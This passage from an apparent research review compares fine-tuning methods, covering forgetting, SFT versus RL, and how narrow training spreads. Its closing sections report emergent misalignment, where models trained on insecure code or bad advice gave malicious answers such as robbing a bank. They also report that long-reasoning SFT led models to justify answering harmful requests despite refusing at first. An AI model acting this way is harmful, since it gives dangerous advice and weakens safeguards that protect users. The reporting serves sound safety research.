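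Qwen3-32B can also call tools, which means writing a structured request for software to run, such as a weather lookup. Its score on the main single-turn tests of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard fell from 89.4% before the Lean training to 4.6% after it.

The researchers first tried to combine tool calling and theorem proving in one model by merging Qwen3-32B and Goedel-Prover. They blended the two models' weights in steps of 10%, interpolating along an arc instead of a straight line. As Qwen's share grew, the merged model called tools more often but proved fewer theorems, and no blend was good at both. This doesn't show that Goedel-Prover had lost the ability to call tools, since blending changes all the weights at once and can damage either skill.

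They then fine-tuned Goedel-Prover on examples of tool use within Lean. They created the examples in four steps:

1. Qwen3-32B worked on Lean problems with a tool that searches a library of theorems.
2. The researchers kept its searches and threw away its proof, which was usually wrong.
3. Goedel-Prover wrote a new proof using the search results.
4. The researchers kept the example only if the proof passed Lean's checks and used a theorem from the search.

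This gave them 18,000 examples, from which they also made sets of 100 and 1,000. The table shows the scores, in percent, before the Lean training, after it, and after further training on each set.

| Test | Qwen3-32B | After Lean training | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn calls | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| Making no call when no tool fits | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 |
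| Basic multi-turn tasks | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Memory tasks (average of three) | 25.8 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 11.2 | 3.7 |

Training on 100 tool-use examples restored most of the model's ability to make single tool calls. Chung and colleagues conclude that the Lean training had suppressed tool use without erasing it. They argue that a model learning from scratch would keep improving with more data, whereas this one did no better with 18,000 examples than with 100.

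That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the model went through the 100 examples 128 times, for a total of 12,800, and the 18,000 only once. The comparison shows that single calls did not require many different examples, but not that they required little training.

The researchers also chose the 100 examples selectively, removing those with trivial searches, favouring those with varied searches and several useful theorems, and balancing the number of tool calls. Qwen3-32B, the model Goedel-Prover was originally trained from, wrote the tool-use steps, so Goedel-Prover was learning to copy the behaviour it had lost.

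The test format was also more familiar than Chung and colleagues suggest. They contrast the XML-style calls in their training data with the JSON calls in the test, but the format specified in their training prompt is a JSON object between XML tags, so the model had practised writing calls in JSON.

Even so, the examples contained only one tool, a search with a single text field, while some leaderboard questions require choosing between many tools. On those questions, Qwen3-32B scored 96.0% before the Lean training, 9.0% after it, and 92.5% after training on the 100 examples. Practice with one search tool could hardly have taught the model to choose between unrelated tools, so it must have kept enough general skill to read the descriptions and pick the right one.

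Results from another version of Goedel-Prover support this. Its developers had given it a further round of reinforcement learning on Lean problems alone, and it scored 18.1% on single-turn calls before it was trained on any of the new examples. Some of its ability to use tools had apparently returned without tool-use training.

The experiment lacked a comparison with a similar model that had never learned to call tools. If that model also reached about 84% after the same 100 examples, the result would be stronger evidence that the skill is easy to learn than that Goedel-Prover had retained it.

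The other rows show that the recovery was incomplete. Goedel-Prover's 95.8% for making no call is misleading because it hardly called any tools. After retraining, it called tools that did not fit, probably because every training example used a tool. On basic multi-turn tasks, it recovered only 17.5 of the 63.5 points it had lost, even though the training examples were multi-turn conversations. More data did not solve this, and the score was 2.0% in a run with 120,000 examples.

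The retrained model used its new skill in proofs. On ProofNet, a set of 186 university-level problems, it solved 48 with up to 32 attempts each, compared with 40 before. The gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of −4.3 to +12.9 percentage points if the scores are treated as separate samples. But 45 of the 48 problems had a correct proof that used a theorem from the search, and none did before the retraining.

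### Do tasks compete for the same parts of the network?

If two tasks rely on the same parts of a model, training on one may overwrite what the other needs. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, looked for such overwriting in four small models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The tasks were sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each.

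To find which connections in the network matter for a task, the researchers hid the key information in the input, such as the word "tedious" in a film review. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the resulting change in the answer and kept the 400 most important. They then compared these sets of connections for 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks. In all four models, pairs whose sets overlapped more tended to have larger losses.

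Shared connections seem to help when two tasks need similar behaviour and to harm when they don't. Training Llama 3.2 1B on Yelp reviews raised its score on film reviews by 52% in relative terms, and the two tasks shared 40% of their most important connections. Training the same model on film reviews cut its score on one translation test by 99%, and those two tasks shared 34%.

Li and colleagues then froze the shared parts and trained only the rest. In nine tests on two of the models, this raised the score on the second task by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These are relative gains, so even the largest may be small in points.

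The experiment supports the idea that changes to shared parts cause some of the loss. But it did not test freezing an equal number of randomly chosen parts, which might also have reduced the loss by limiting how much the model could change. And because the experiment froze the shared parts before any damage occurred, it does not show whether a damaged ability can be recovered.

### Taking the ability from the starting model

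A developer who still has the starting model may not need to recover anything from the fine-tuned one. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses the two models together, with no further training:

1. The fine-tuned model answers the question.
2. The starting model receives the question, that answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.
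3. The starting model writes the final answer.

The researchers tested it on the 19 fine-tuned models behind the 33.2-point average loss mentioned earlier, each paired with its starting model. The fine-tuned models specialised in mathematics, programming or estimating the nutritional content of meals. For each pair, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models their method closed:

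recovery = (combined score − lower score) / (higher score − lower score)

| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Combined | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 95.0% |
| Programming | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 94.1% |
| Format rules in maths answers | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 | 85.1% |
| Questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | 93.1 | 91.7% |
| Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 | 95.2% |

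On the format rules, the method closed about 85% of the gap ((45.8 − 21.3)/(50.1 − 21.3)). Across all the tests, it kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and closed 94.2% of the gap in general abilities. It requires running two models for every question.

The starting model, which never lost its general abilities, writes the final answer, so the high recovery is not evidence that the fine-tuned models' abilities were only suppressed. In a control experiment, the fine-tuned nutrition models received their own first answer and the same instruction. They replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time, slightly less than before. A second attempt with extra context did not bring the ability back, although another prompt might.

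*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network to the fine-tuned model. The network corrects the model's internal state on general questions and switches off on questions from the specialised task. In the main test, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the starting models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on the specialised tasks.

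The 93.4% is a share of the whole score, not of the part that fine-tuning removed. The researchers also trained the repairs on general questions with correct answers, so some of the improvement could be new learning. But the side network is only about 0.13% the size of the main model, so most of the knowledge behind the general score probably came from the fine-tuned model.

### Can suppression turn into erasure?

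Fine-tuning can suppress an ability at first, then erase it if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues showed this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), using an artificial grammar with six equivalent ways to expand each symbol. They trained small transformers on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six expansions.

The models soon stopped writing the other three expansions. But when these appeared earlier in a text, the models still treated them as equivalent to the permitted ones and used them to predict what came next. The models lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

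The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, η:

steps until the behaviour stops ∝ 1/η

steps until the internal features decay ∝ 1/η²

If a developer cuts the learning rate to a third, the behaviour takes three times as many steps to disappear, but the features take nine times as many. According to Luo and colleagues, this is because the training data consistently suppresses the behaviour, while the features wear away through random changes from batch to batch that partly cancel out. This may be one reason why a low learning rate protects old skills, and why thousands of small updates can still do harm.

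Luo and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned network on the full grammar and measured how fast it recovered compared with a network starting from random weights, a comparison missing for Goedel-Prover. The grammar has four levels, like words within phrases within sentences. When retraining began soon after suppression, the fine-tuned network relearned the upper three levels much faster than the random one learned them. After very long fine-tuning, it was faster only at the top level and slower at the other three. This test used a single training run.

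Relearning began to slow while the internal features were still intact, because continued training made the missing expansions less and less probable. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that the ability was erased, though fast recovery is good evidence that it was suppressed.

The same pattern appeared in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing in French long before step 100, but its internal handling of French began to deteriorate only later. It recovered at once if retraining on French started before this deterioration, and much more slowly if retraining started afterward. In two larger models for writing code, Luo and colleagues found this delay only in some cases.

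Suppression therefore explains sudden losses and quick recoveries well, but it doesn't explain the slow decline that follows or Goedel-Prover's poor multi-turn scores. The long Lean training may have eroded the multi-turn skill, or the new examples may have taught habits that interfered with it. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could take copies of the model saved at different points in the Lean training and retrain each on the same examples. If the later copies recovered less, the Lean training would be the more likely cause.

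## Do written reasoning and reinforcement learning transfer better than imitation?

In most direct comparisons, models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better on other tasks than models trained to imitate answers. The difference depends partly on what the imitated answers contain, since training on bare answers does more harm than training on examples with written reasoning. In two studies, models trained to imitate well-chosen examples matched or beat RL models on many tests. Few comparisons hold everything else equal, so it is unclear how much RL itself contributes.

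### Four ways to train a model on tables

In *Reasoning-Table*, Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mix of table datasets in four ways. The first was SFT on questions and final answers alone. The second was SFT on solutions that stronger models had written out, filtered to those that reached the right answer. The other two used GRPO, one starting from the original model and the other from the model trained on written solutions. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right.

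The table gives the average score on seven training datasets, then the scores on two tests the models had not trained on, AIT-QA and TableBench. AIT-QA has questions about airline companies' tables, and TableBench questions involve calculation and fact-checking.

| Training | Seven training datasets | AIT-QA | TableBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 86.2 | 51.2 |
| SFT on answers alone | 49.8 | 61.9 | 32.1 |
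| SFT with reasoning | 56.7 | 62.3 | 51.8 |
| RL alone | 60.1 | 89.3 | 58.3 |
| SFT with reasoning, then RL | 62.6 | 91.3 | 60.7 |

SFT on answers alone lowered the model's score by 24.3 points on AIT-QA and 19.1 on TableBench, while RL alone raised it by 3.1 and 7.1. If each test had 500 questions, both losses would be far outside sampling error, and the 95% interval for RL's gain would be −0.9 to +7.2 points on AIT-QA and +1.0 to +13.3 on TableBench. RL's gains are consistent with those on CRT-QA after GRPO training on SQL.

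RL and SFT on answers alone differ in both the training method and whether the model works through a problem before answering, which RL allowed and SFT trained it not to do. After SFT, the model got worse even on some of the datasets it had trained on, dropping from 27.5% to 15.9% on MultiHiertt, where questions often need several steps of calculation. Skipping the working would explain that drop, whereas specialising too much in the training data would not. Lei and colleagues' prompt for these training examples asks for a step-by-step answer, so SFT may also have taught the model to ignore that request.

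SFT with reasoning is a fairer comparison with RL. Including reasoning removed the whole loss on TableBench, which suggests that its absence had caused the loss. On AIT-QA the model still scored 23.9 points below its starting score, so something else about imitation lowered its performance there. As with CRT-QA, we can't tell from the scores whether the model misread the tables or answered in the wrong form.

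In another test, on WikiTableQuestions, SFT with reasoning and RL alone scored about the same, at 72.4% and 72.8%. When the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of the tables, SFT with reasoning fell to 57.7% and RL alone to 66.8%. Shuffling can change the right answer to a few questions, such as which ferry comes last in the list, but this affects both models.

The two methods still differed in other ways. The SFT learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the RL rate and high enough to have damaged instruction following in Deng and Mihalcea's Qwen model. The written solutions also covered only questions that the stronger models could solve, which left 1,475 of 7,830 examples for MultiHiertt.

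### What happens when the rules change?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues first used SFT to teach Llama-3.2-Vision-11B the basic form of each task. From that starting point, they continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

One task was General Points, a card game in which players combine card values to make 24. In the other, V-IRL, the model follows directions through real streets. Each task had a text version and an image version. After training the model, the researchers changed the rules and stated the new ones in the prompt. Face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10, and the navigation commands changed from compass points to relative directions such as "left". In separate tests of vision, they trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it on routes in New York and tested it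 in other cities.

| What changed | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, in images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Commands, in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Commands, in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL raised all six scores, and further SFT lowered them all. RL's advantage varied a lot, and RL gained only about three points on the new card values.

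Much of RL's benefit in the card game depended on repeated feedback, which ordinary SFT does not provide. A checking program commented on each answer, and the model could then try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one check per problem, RL's gain on the new card values was 0.5 points, compared with 6.0 points with ten checks.

When RL started without any prior SFT, the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program could not extract an answer to reward, and every run failed. RL also failed to restore performance under new rules when the model had already had too much SFT.

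### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL when both used written reasoning. The researchers trained a raw model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, they trained it on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers.

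| Test | Before | SFT with long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
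| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The SFT and RL models performed similarly in mathematics, science and planning. They differed most on tests that need little reasoning, where SFT seriously hurt performance but RL did not.

Some of that damage probably concerns the form of the replies. On HaluEval's yes-or-no questions, a score of 2.3% is so far below guessing that the model can rarely have given a usable answer. The researchers also had each model write an email resigning from a job, and counted the words that the starting model would have ranked differently at that point in the reply. The RL model's email had 14 such words. The SFT model's had 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", a habit carried over from maths problems that the email did not call for.

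Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models and reported that RL-trained ones transferred better. They ranked the models with this index:

transferability = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain in mathematics)

The index can be misleading, so the individual test scores are better evidence than its rankings. In the paper's own experiment, another SFT model, trained on shorter solutions, scored 741.5 for transfer to other reasoning tests, while the RL model scored 79.6. Yet the RL model was more accurate on three of the four tests. The index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for the SFT model, and this inflated its score. Both models' averages also depended mostly on ACPBench, where the starting score was so low that even a small improvement looked very large.

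### Why RL might stay closer to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed that RL protects old skills because it changes the model's behaviour as little as the new task allows. Their explanation has four steps:

1. The starting model already gives several different answers to the same question, and some are right.
2. RL draws its training examples from these answers, so it can reinforce only what the model already sometimes does.
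3. Training makes the right answers more likely and keeps their proportions to one another roughly the same.
4. The next examples come from the slightly changed model, so each step starts from the model's current behaviour.

SFT pulls the model towards the reference answer, however unlikely the model was to write it. On the ferry question, for example, a correct query can put either the route or the year condition first. Suppose the starting model writes correct queries with the route first 30% of the time and with the year first 10% of the time, and writes a wrong query otherwise. The last column gives the KL divergence D(trained ‖ starting).

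| Model | Route first | Year first | Wrong | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| After ideal RL | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 |
| After SFT on year-first queries | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

Both trained models always answer correctly, but the SFT model has moved much further from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where an answer earns either 1 or 0, RL reaches the correct behaviour while moving the model as little as possible. The proof relies on assumptions about which behaviours a model can represent, and these may not hold for real neural networks.

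#### Tests of the explanation

One study trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) with different settings. It then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between scores on the new task and on six general tests. The RL models' general scores barely changed as they improved at the new task, while SFT models with the same new-task score lost more on the general tests.

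This design compares forgetting when SFT and RL have learned the same amount, but the lowest SFT learning rate was 1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the highest rate that Deng and Mihalcea recommended for their LLaMA model. RL caused little forgetting at rates in the same range, so the learning rate alone does not explain the difference. A lower rate might still have given SFT a better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

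The researchers also built a toy problem from pictures of handwritten digits, so that they could test many possible causes with little compute. A small network had to show whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind, so many behaviours were correct. It had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, which served as the old skill.

In the toy problem, the trained model's distance from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, distance accounted for 71%. Both distance figures use D(starting ‖ trained). The proof uses the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy problem, at 93%.

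Two further results suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. In the toy problem, SFT caused less forgetting than RL when it used the correct labels calculated to be closest to the starting model's behaviour. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model had about the same trade-off as RL.

#### Does the model have to learn from its own answers?

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the model's own attempts and also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested which difference affects forgetting. A version of RL that learned only from the model's correct attempts caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that used wrong examples from another model caused about as much as SFT.

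*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger models. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks, both in points. REINFORCE is a simpler form of RL that does not compare attempts within a group. Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

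| Trained on | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

On Countdown, the model learned about as much from SFT as from REINFORCE, but only SFT reduced its performance on the other tasks. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The SFT learning rate was again high, at 1 × 10⁻⁴ by default. When SFT used the model's own answers, a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less, even with more passes through the data.

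SFT on the model's own answers still caused considerable forgetting when the researchers collected those answers only once, before training. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass, SFT matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the trained task and caused little or no forgetting. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

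Chen and colleagues disagree with Shenfeld's group about KL divergence, reporting that its link to forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. They instead explain forgetting using bell curves to represent skills. If one curve has to cover both old and new skills, an RL-like rule loses slightly more of the old skill than an SFT-like rule does (0.70 against 0.64 on their scale). If each skill has its own curve, the SFT-like rule loses 0.12 of the old skill, while the RL-like rule moves the new skill's curve and leaves the old one largely intact. On this account, RL protects old skills only in a model that can change one kind of behaviour without disturbing the others.

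Measurements on real models fit both accounts. On maths problems, Huan's RL model had a KL divergence of 0.084 from the starting model, compared with 0.372 for the SFT model trained on shorter solutions. On IFEval prompts, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283. Neither comparison shows whether the divergence caused the losses.

### Can better examples close the gap?

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and colleagues argue that much of SFT's poor record comes from the examples used for training. As described earlier, varying the command names in the prompts taught models to follow new ones. The researchers also tested written reasoning and harder problems. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on General Points, in percent. The training problems used four cards and counted face cards as 10.

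| Training | Same rules | Face cards worth 5 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 61 | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 3 | 1 |
| Written reasoning | 95 | 90 | 80 | 26 |
| Written reasoning, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 84 | 29 |
| RL after brief SFT | 93 | 80 | 69 | 22 |

Varied prompts helped the model apply a new rule but did almost nothing for harder problems. Written reasoning helped with both. It teaches the model to try combinations, a search the model can also use on larger numbers, while finished equations alone give it no practice in searching. Llama showed the same pattern, except that RL beat SFT with five cards, 37% to 23%.

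SFT with both changes beat RL on most of these tests, but the comparison favours SFT in some respects. Llama learned Sokoban poorly with RL, solving only 43% of the original puzzles, compared with 99% after SFT with reasoning, so its weak results on harder puzzles are unsurprising. The researchers also used average scores on these same tests to choose which saved copy of each model to report.

The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks, so the successful SFT models were imitating an RL model. Producing the examples still required RL, though this does not weaken the claim that SFT can generalise. Their success also fits Shenfeld's finding that SFT on an RL model's answers can match RL.

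In the same paper, Lin and colleagues tested whether SFT transfers poorly because it moves the model too far from its starting point. They added penalties to SFT for moving away. This worked better than ordinary answer-only SFT when the instructions changed, but it helped less than varying the prompts. Moving too far may therefore be only part of the problem.

### Scores that dip and then recover

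In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that some studies stopped training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, the model showed a large gain in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, much as Huan's group had found. When they continued for eight passes, scores in programming, science and instruction following first dropped, then recovered and ended above their starting level.

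Early in training, the model wrote extremely long replies and kept returning to approaches that did not work. It had apparently learned to sound like a careful reasoner but not yet to reason carefully. Later, its replies became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more checking.

More computation does not fully explain the recovery. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA and 63.4% on IFEval, while one pass through 20,000 problems gave 46.8% and 59.8%. When solutions are long, repeating the same examples seems to help the model learn the method.

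This appears to conflict with the finding that a third pass harmed TAMA, the table model that Deng and Mihalcea trained, but the tasks and starting models differ. TAMA's answers were mostly short, and its starting model already followed instructions well. Ren and colleagues started from raw models, which have less of that ability to lose and can improve just by learning to give a complete answer. Their results are therefore better evidence about learning new skills than about preserving old ones.

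#### The recovery depends on the data and the model

The researchers also tried three other training sets. The first had the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning, the second had shorter human-written solutions of mixed quality, and the third had only Countdown games with long reasoning. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base's scores after eight passes.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
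|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Maths, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Maths, mixed-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The Countdown result is the most informative about written reasoning because the game teaches very little mathematics, yet training on it raised scores in competition mathematics, programming and science. The training examples show how to try an approach, notice that it has failed and go back, and the model could use those steps on other tasks. The gain did not extend to following instructions, where training on final solutions without long reasoning worked best.

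Training on poor solutions lowered the model's scores on all four tests, with little or no recovery. Weaker models also benefited less. In the Qwen3 family, the 4- and 8-billion-weight models recovered but gained less, and the 1.7-billion-weight model ended with marginal gains or losses. The 20-billion-weight InternLM2.5, from another family, gained in science but fell from 51.1% to 46.9% on IFEval. Training for too long can also lower scores. Even the 14-billion-weight model's maths scores declined when it was trained for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate.

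Long-reasoning SFT improved reasoning but weakened safety. In all three models tested, it made harmful requests succeed much more often, while training on the same problems without the long reasoning had a far smaller effect. The trained models often began with a warning, then gave a justification for answering anyway, such as that the information was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues found such justifications in 67.3% of replies after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. They suggest that the models learned a habit of working around obstacles and extended it to their own refusals.

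They also ran GRPO on the same starting model and questions, with the same batch size, response limit and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on general abilities were mixed. They do not claim that SFT is better overall, because GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward and the two runs used different amounts of computation.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text, and tries to close the gap in generalization between RL and SFT by filtering the SFT examples. Ren's group also cites an ICML 2026 workshop paper by Hou and colleagues, which reports that the source and mix of SFT data can change the size of the gap.

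### What would a fair comparison hold equal?

A fair test of SFT against RL needs the same starting model and the same questions. Both methods should let the model reason in writing, or neither should. Both should use the same number of updates, because performance can drop temporarily during training. The models should also reach the same score on the trained task, since otherwise one may have forgotten less only because it learned less. The table shows how far each study meets the last four conditions.

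| Study | Questions | Written reasoning | Amount of training | Score on trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Fewer for SFT | Both | Different | Equal on one dataset |
| Chu and colleagues | Same tasks | No long reasoning in SFT | Equal computation | Not always close |
| Huan and colleagues | Nearly the same | Both | Not given in the main text | Close |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Nearly the same | Both, in maths and science | Varied for both | Equal |
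| Chen and colleagues | Same tasks | Not controlled | Two passes each | Close in some cases |
| Lin and colleagues | Same tasks | Both | Different | Close in the card game |
| Ren and colleagues | Same | Both | Equal updates | Higher for SFT in maths |

No study meets all the conditions, and the results depend on which conditions a study meets. When RL and SFT had equal or similar scores on the trained task, RL usually preserved or improved other skills more. The main exception is Lin's card game, where the SFT examples came from an RL-trained model. In Ren's comparison, which used the same number of updates for both methods, SFT did better at reasoning. But RL can use more compute per update. In Shenfeld's experiments, for example, GRPO generated 64 attempts per question.

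For SQL and tables, the most useful missing comparison would separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of where the answers come from. Researchers could train three copies of a model on the same SQL questions: one with GRPO, one on a stronger model's reasoning, and one on its own correct solutions, collected again before each training pass. They could then compare the copies on table questions at equal SQL accuracy. If training on the model's own solutions worked as well as GRPO, developers could get most of RL's benefit from a simpler form of SFT.

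## Why can training on one narrow task change behaviour far outside it?

Training changes both a model's skill, which is how well it does a task, and its behaviour, which is how it acts, including when a user asks for something unrelated to the training. For example, training a model on text-to-SQL might make it better at adding up seats in the ferry table, which is a transfer of skill, but it might also make the model answer a request for holiday ideas with an SQL query, which is a transfer of behaviour. Researchers measure skill by accuracy and behaviour by the share of replies that show it.

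A habit that fits every training example can spread to other prompts because nothing in the training data discourages it there. Researchers have seen this with harmless and dangerous habits, but they disagree about how it happens inside the model.

### Poetry training and general instructions

A raw model asked for a tiramisu recipe may continue with a second request instead of a recipe. Developers usually correct this with instruction tuning, which is SFT on many kinds of request. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two raw models on only one kind of request, such as writing a poem from its title.

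They then gave the models general requests from a test called AlpacaEval. An AI judge compared each reply with one from a version of the same starting model that had been instruction-tuned on 1,030 varied examples. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the narrowly trained model won, averaged over five training runs. Two equally good models would each win 50%.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
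|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The models mostly gave sensible replies, except after chess training. For example, when asked how US states got their names, the poetry model explained the names instead of writing a poem.

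The raw models already had much of the ability to answer requests. In about 80% of comparisons, raw Llama gave a higher probability to the right reply for a request than to a good reply for some other request. Training on replies alone, with the requests removed, gave a 43% win rate. Hewitt and colleagues got a 24.4% win rate from raw Llama without any training, by adjusting its word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its reply got longer, discouraged repeated words, and changed the probabilities of 15 particular words. So a simple change can turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests, and many kinds of narrow training may happen to make such a change.

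The effect has limits. The narrow models still lost at least two-thirds of their comparisons. The chess models replied to almost everything with a chess game, and the researchers think this is partly because nearly all chess games open in the same few ways. The same reasoning might explain why the mT5 model trained on RTE answered "True" or "False" to unrelated questions. The maths-trained model used its trained style on questions that resembled its training problems and ended many other replies with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions did.

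Hewitt and colleagues also chose how long to train each model based on how well it followed general requests. Their results therefore show how large the effect of narrow training can be, and the effect might be smaller for a developer who only wanted good poems.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a dangerous version of this effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. One such flaw lets a stranger run their own SQL commands on a database. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. The researchers then asked the models open questions unrelated to code, and some of the replies were malicious.

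In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) give the original misalignment rates as roughly 20% of replies for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They repeated the Qwen experiment and found that 6.6% of coherent replies were misaligned (95% interval 4.3% to 10.1%). In both studies, an AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 100, and a reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

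*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on both the flaws in the code and the context in which the model learned to write them.

Training data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

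Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on only 200 harmless examples, which suggests that the insecure-code training had suppressed the model's good behaviour without erasing it. But such recoveries can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice no longer affected the model. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

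Harmless-looking data can also change behaviour. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on right-leaning or left-leaning answers to economics questions. Its answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted in the same direction, while its general capabilities stayed intact. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a model trained on old-fashioned bird names began to respond as if it were in the 19th century.

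### How the effect varies

#### Models and training methods

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with LoRA at several ranks and with full fine-tuning. A higher rank gives LoRA more weights to train. The table shows the percentage of replies to the eight original test questions that were misaligned, both among all replies and among only the coherent replies in prose.

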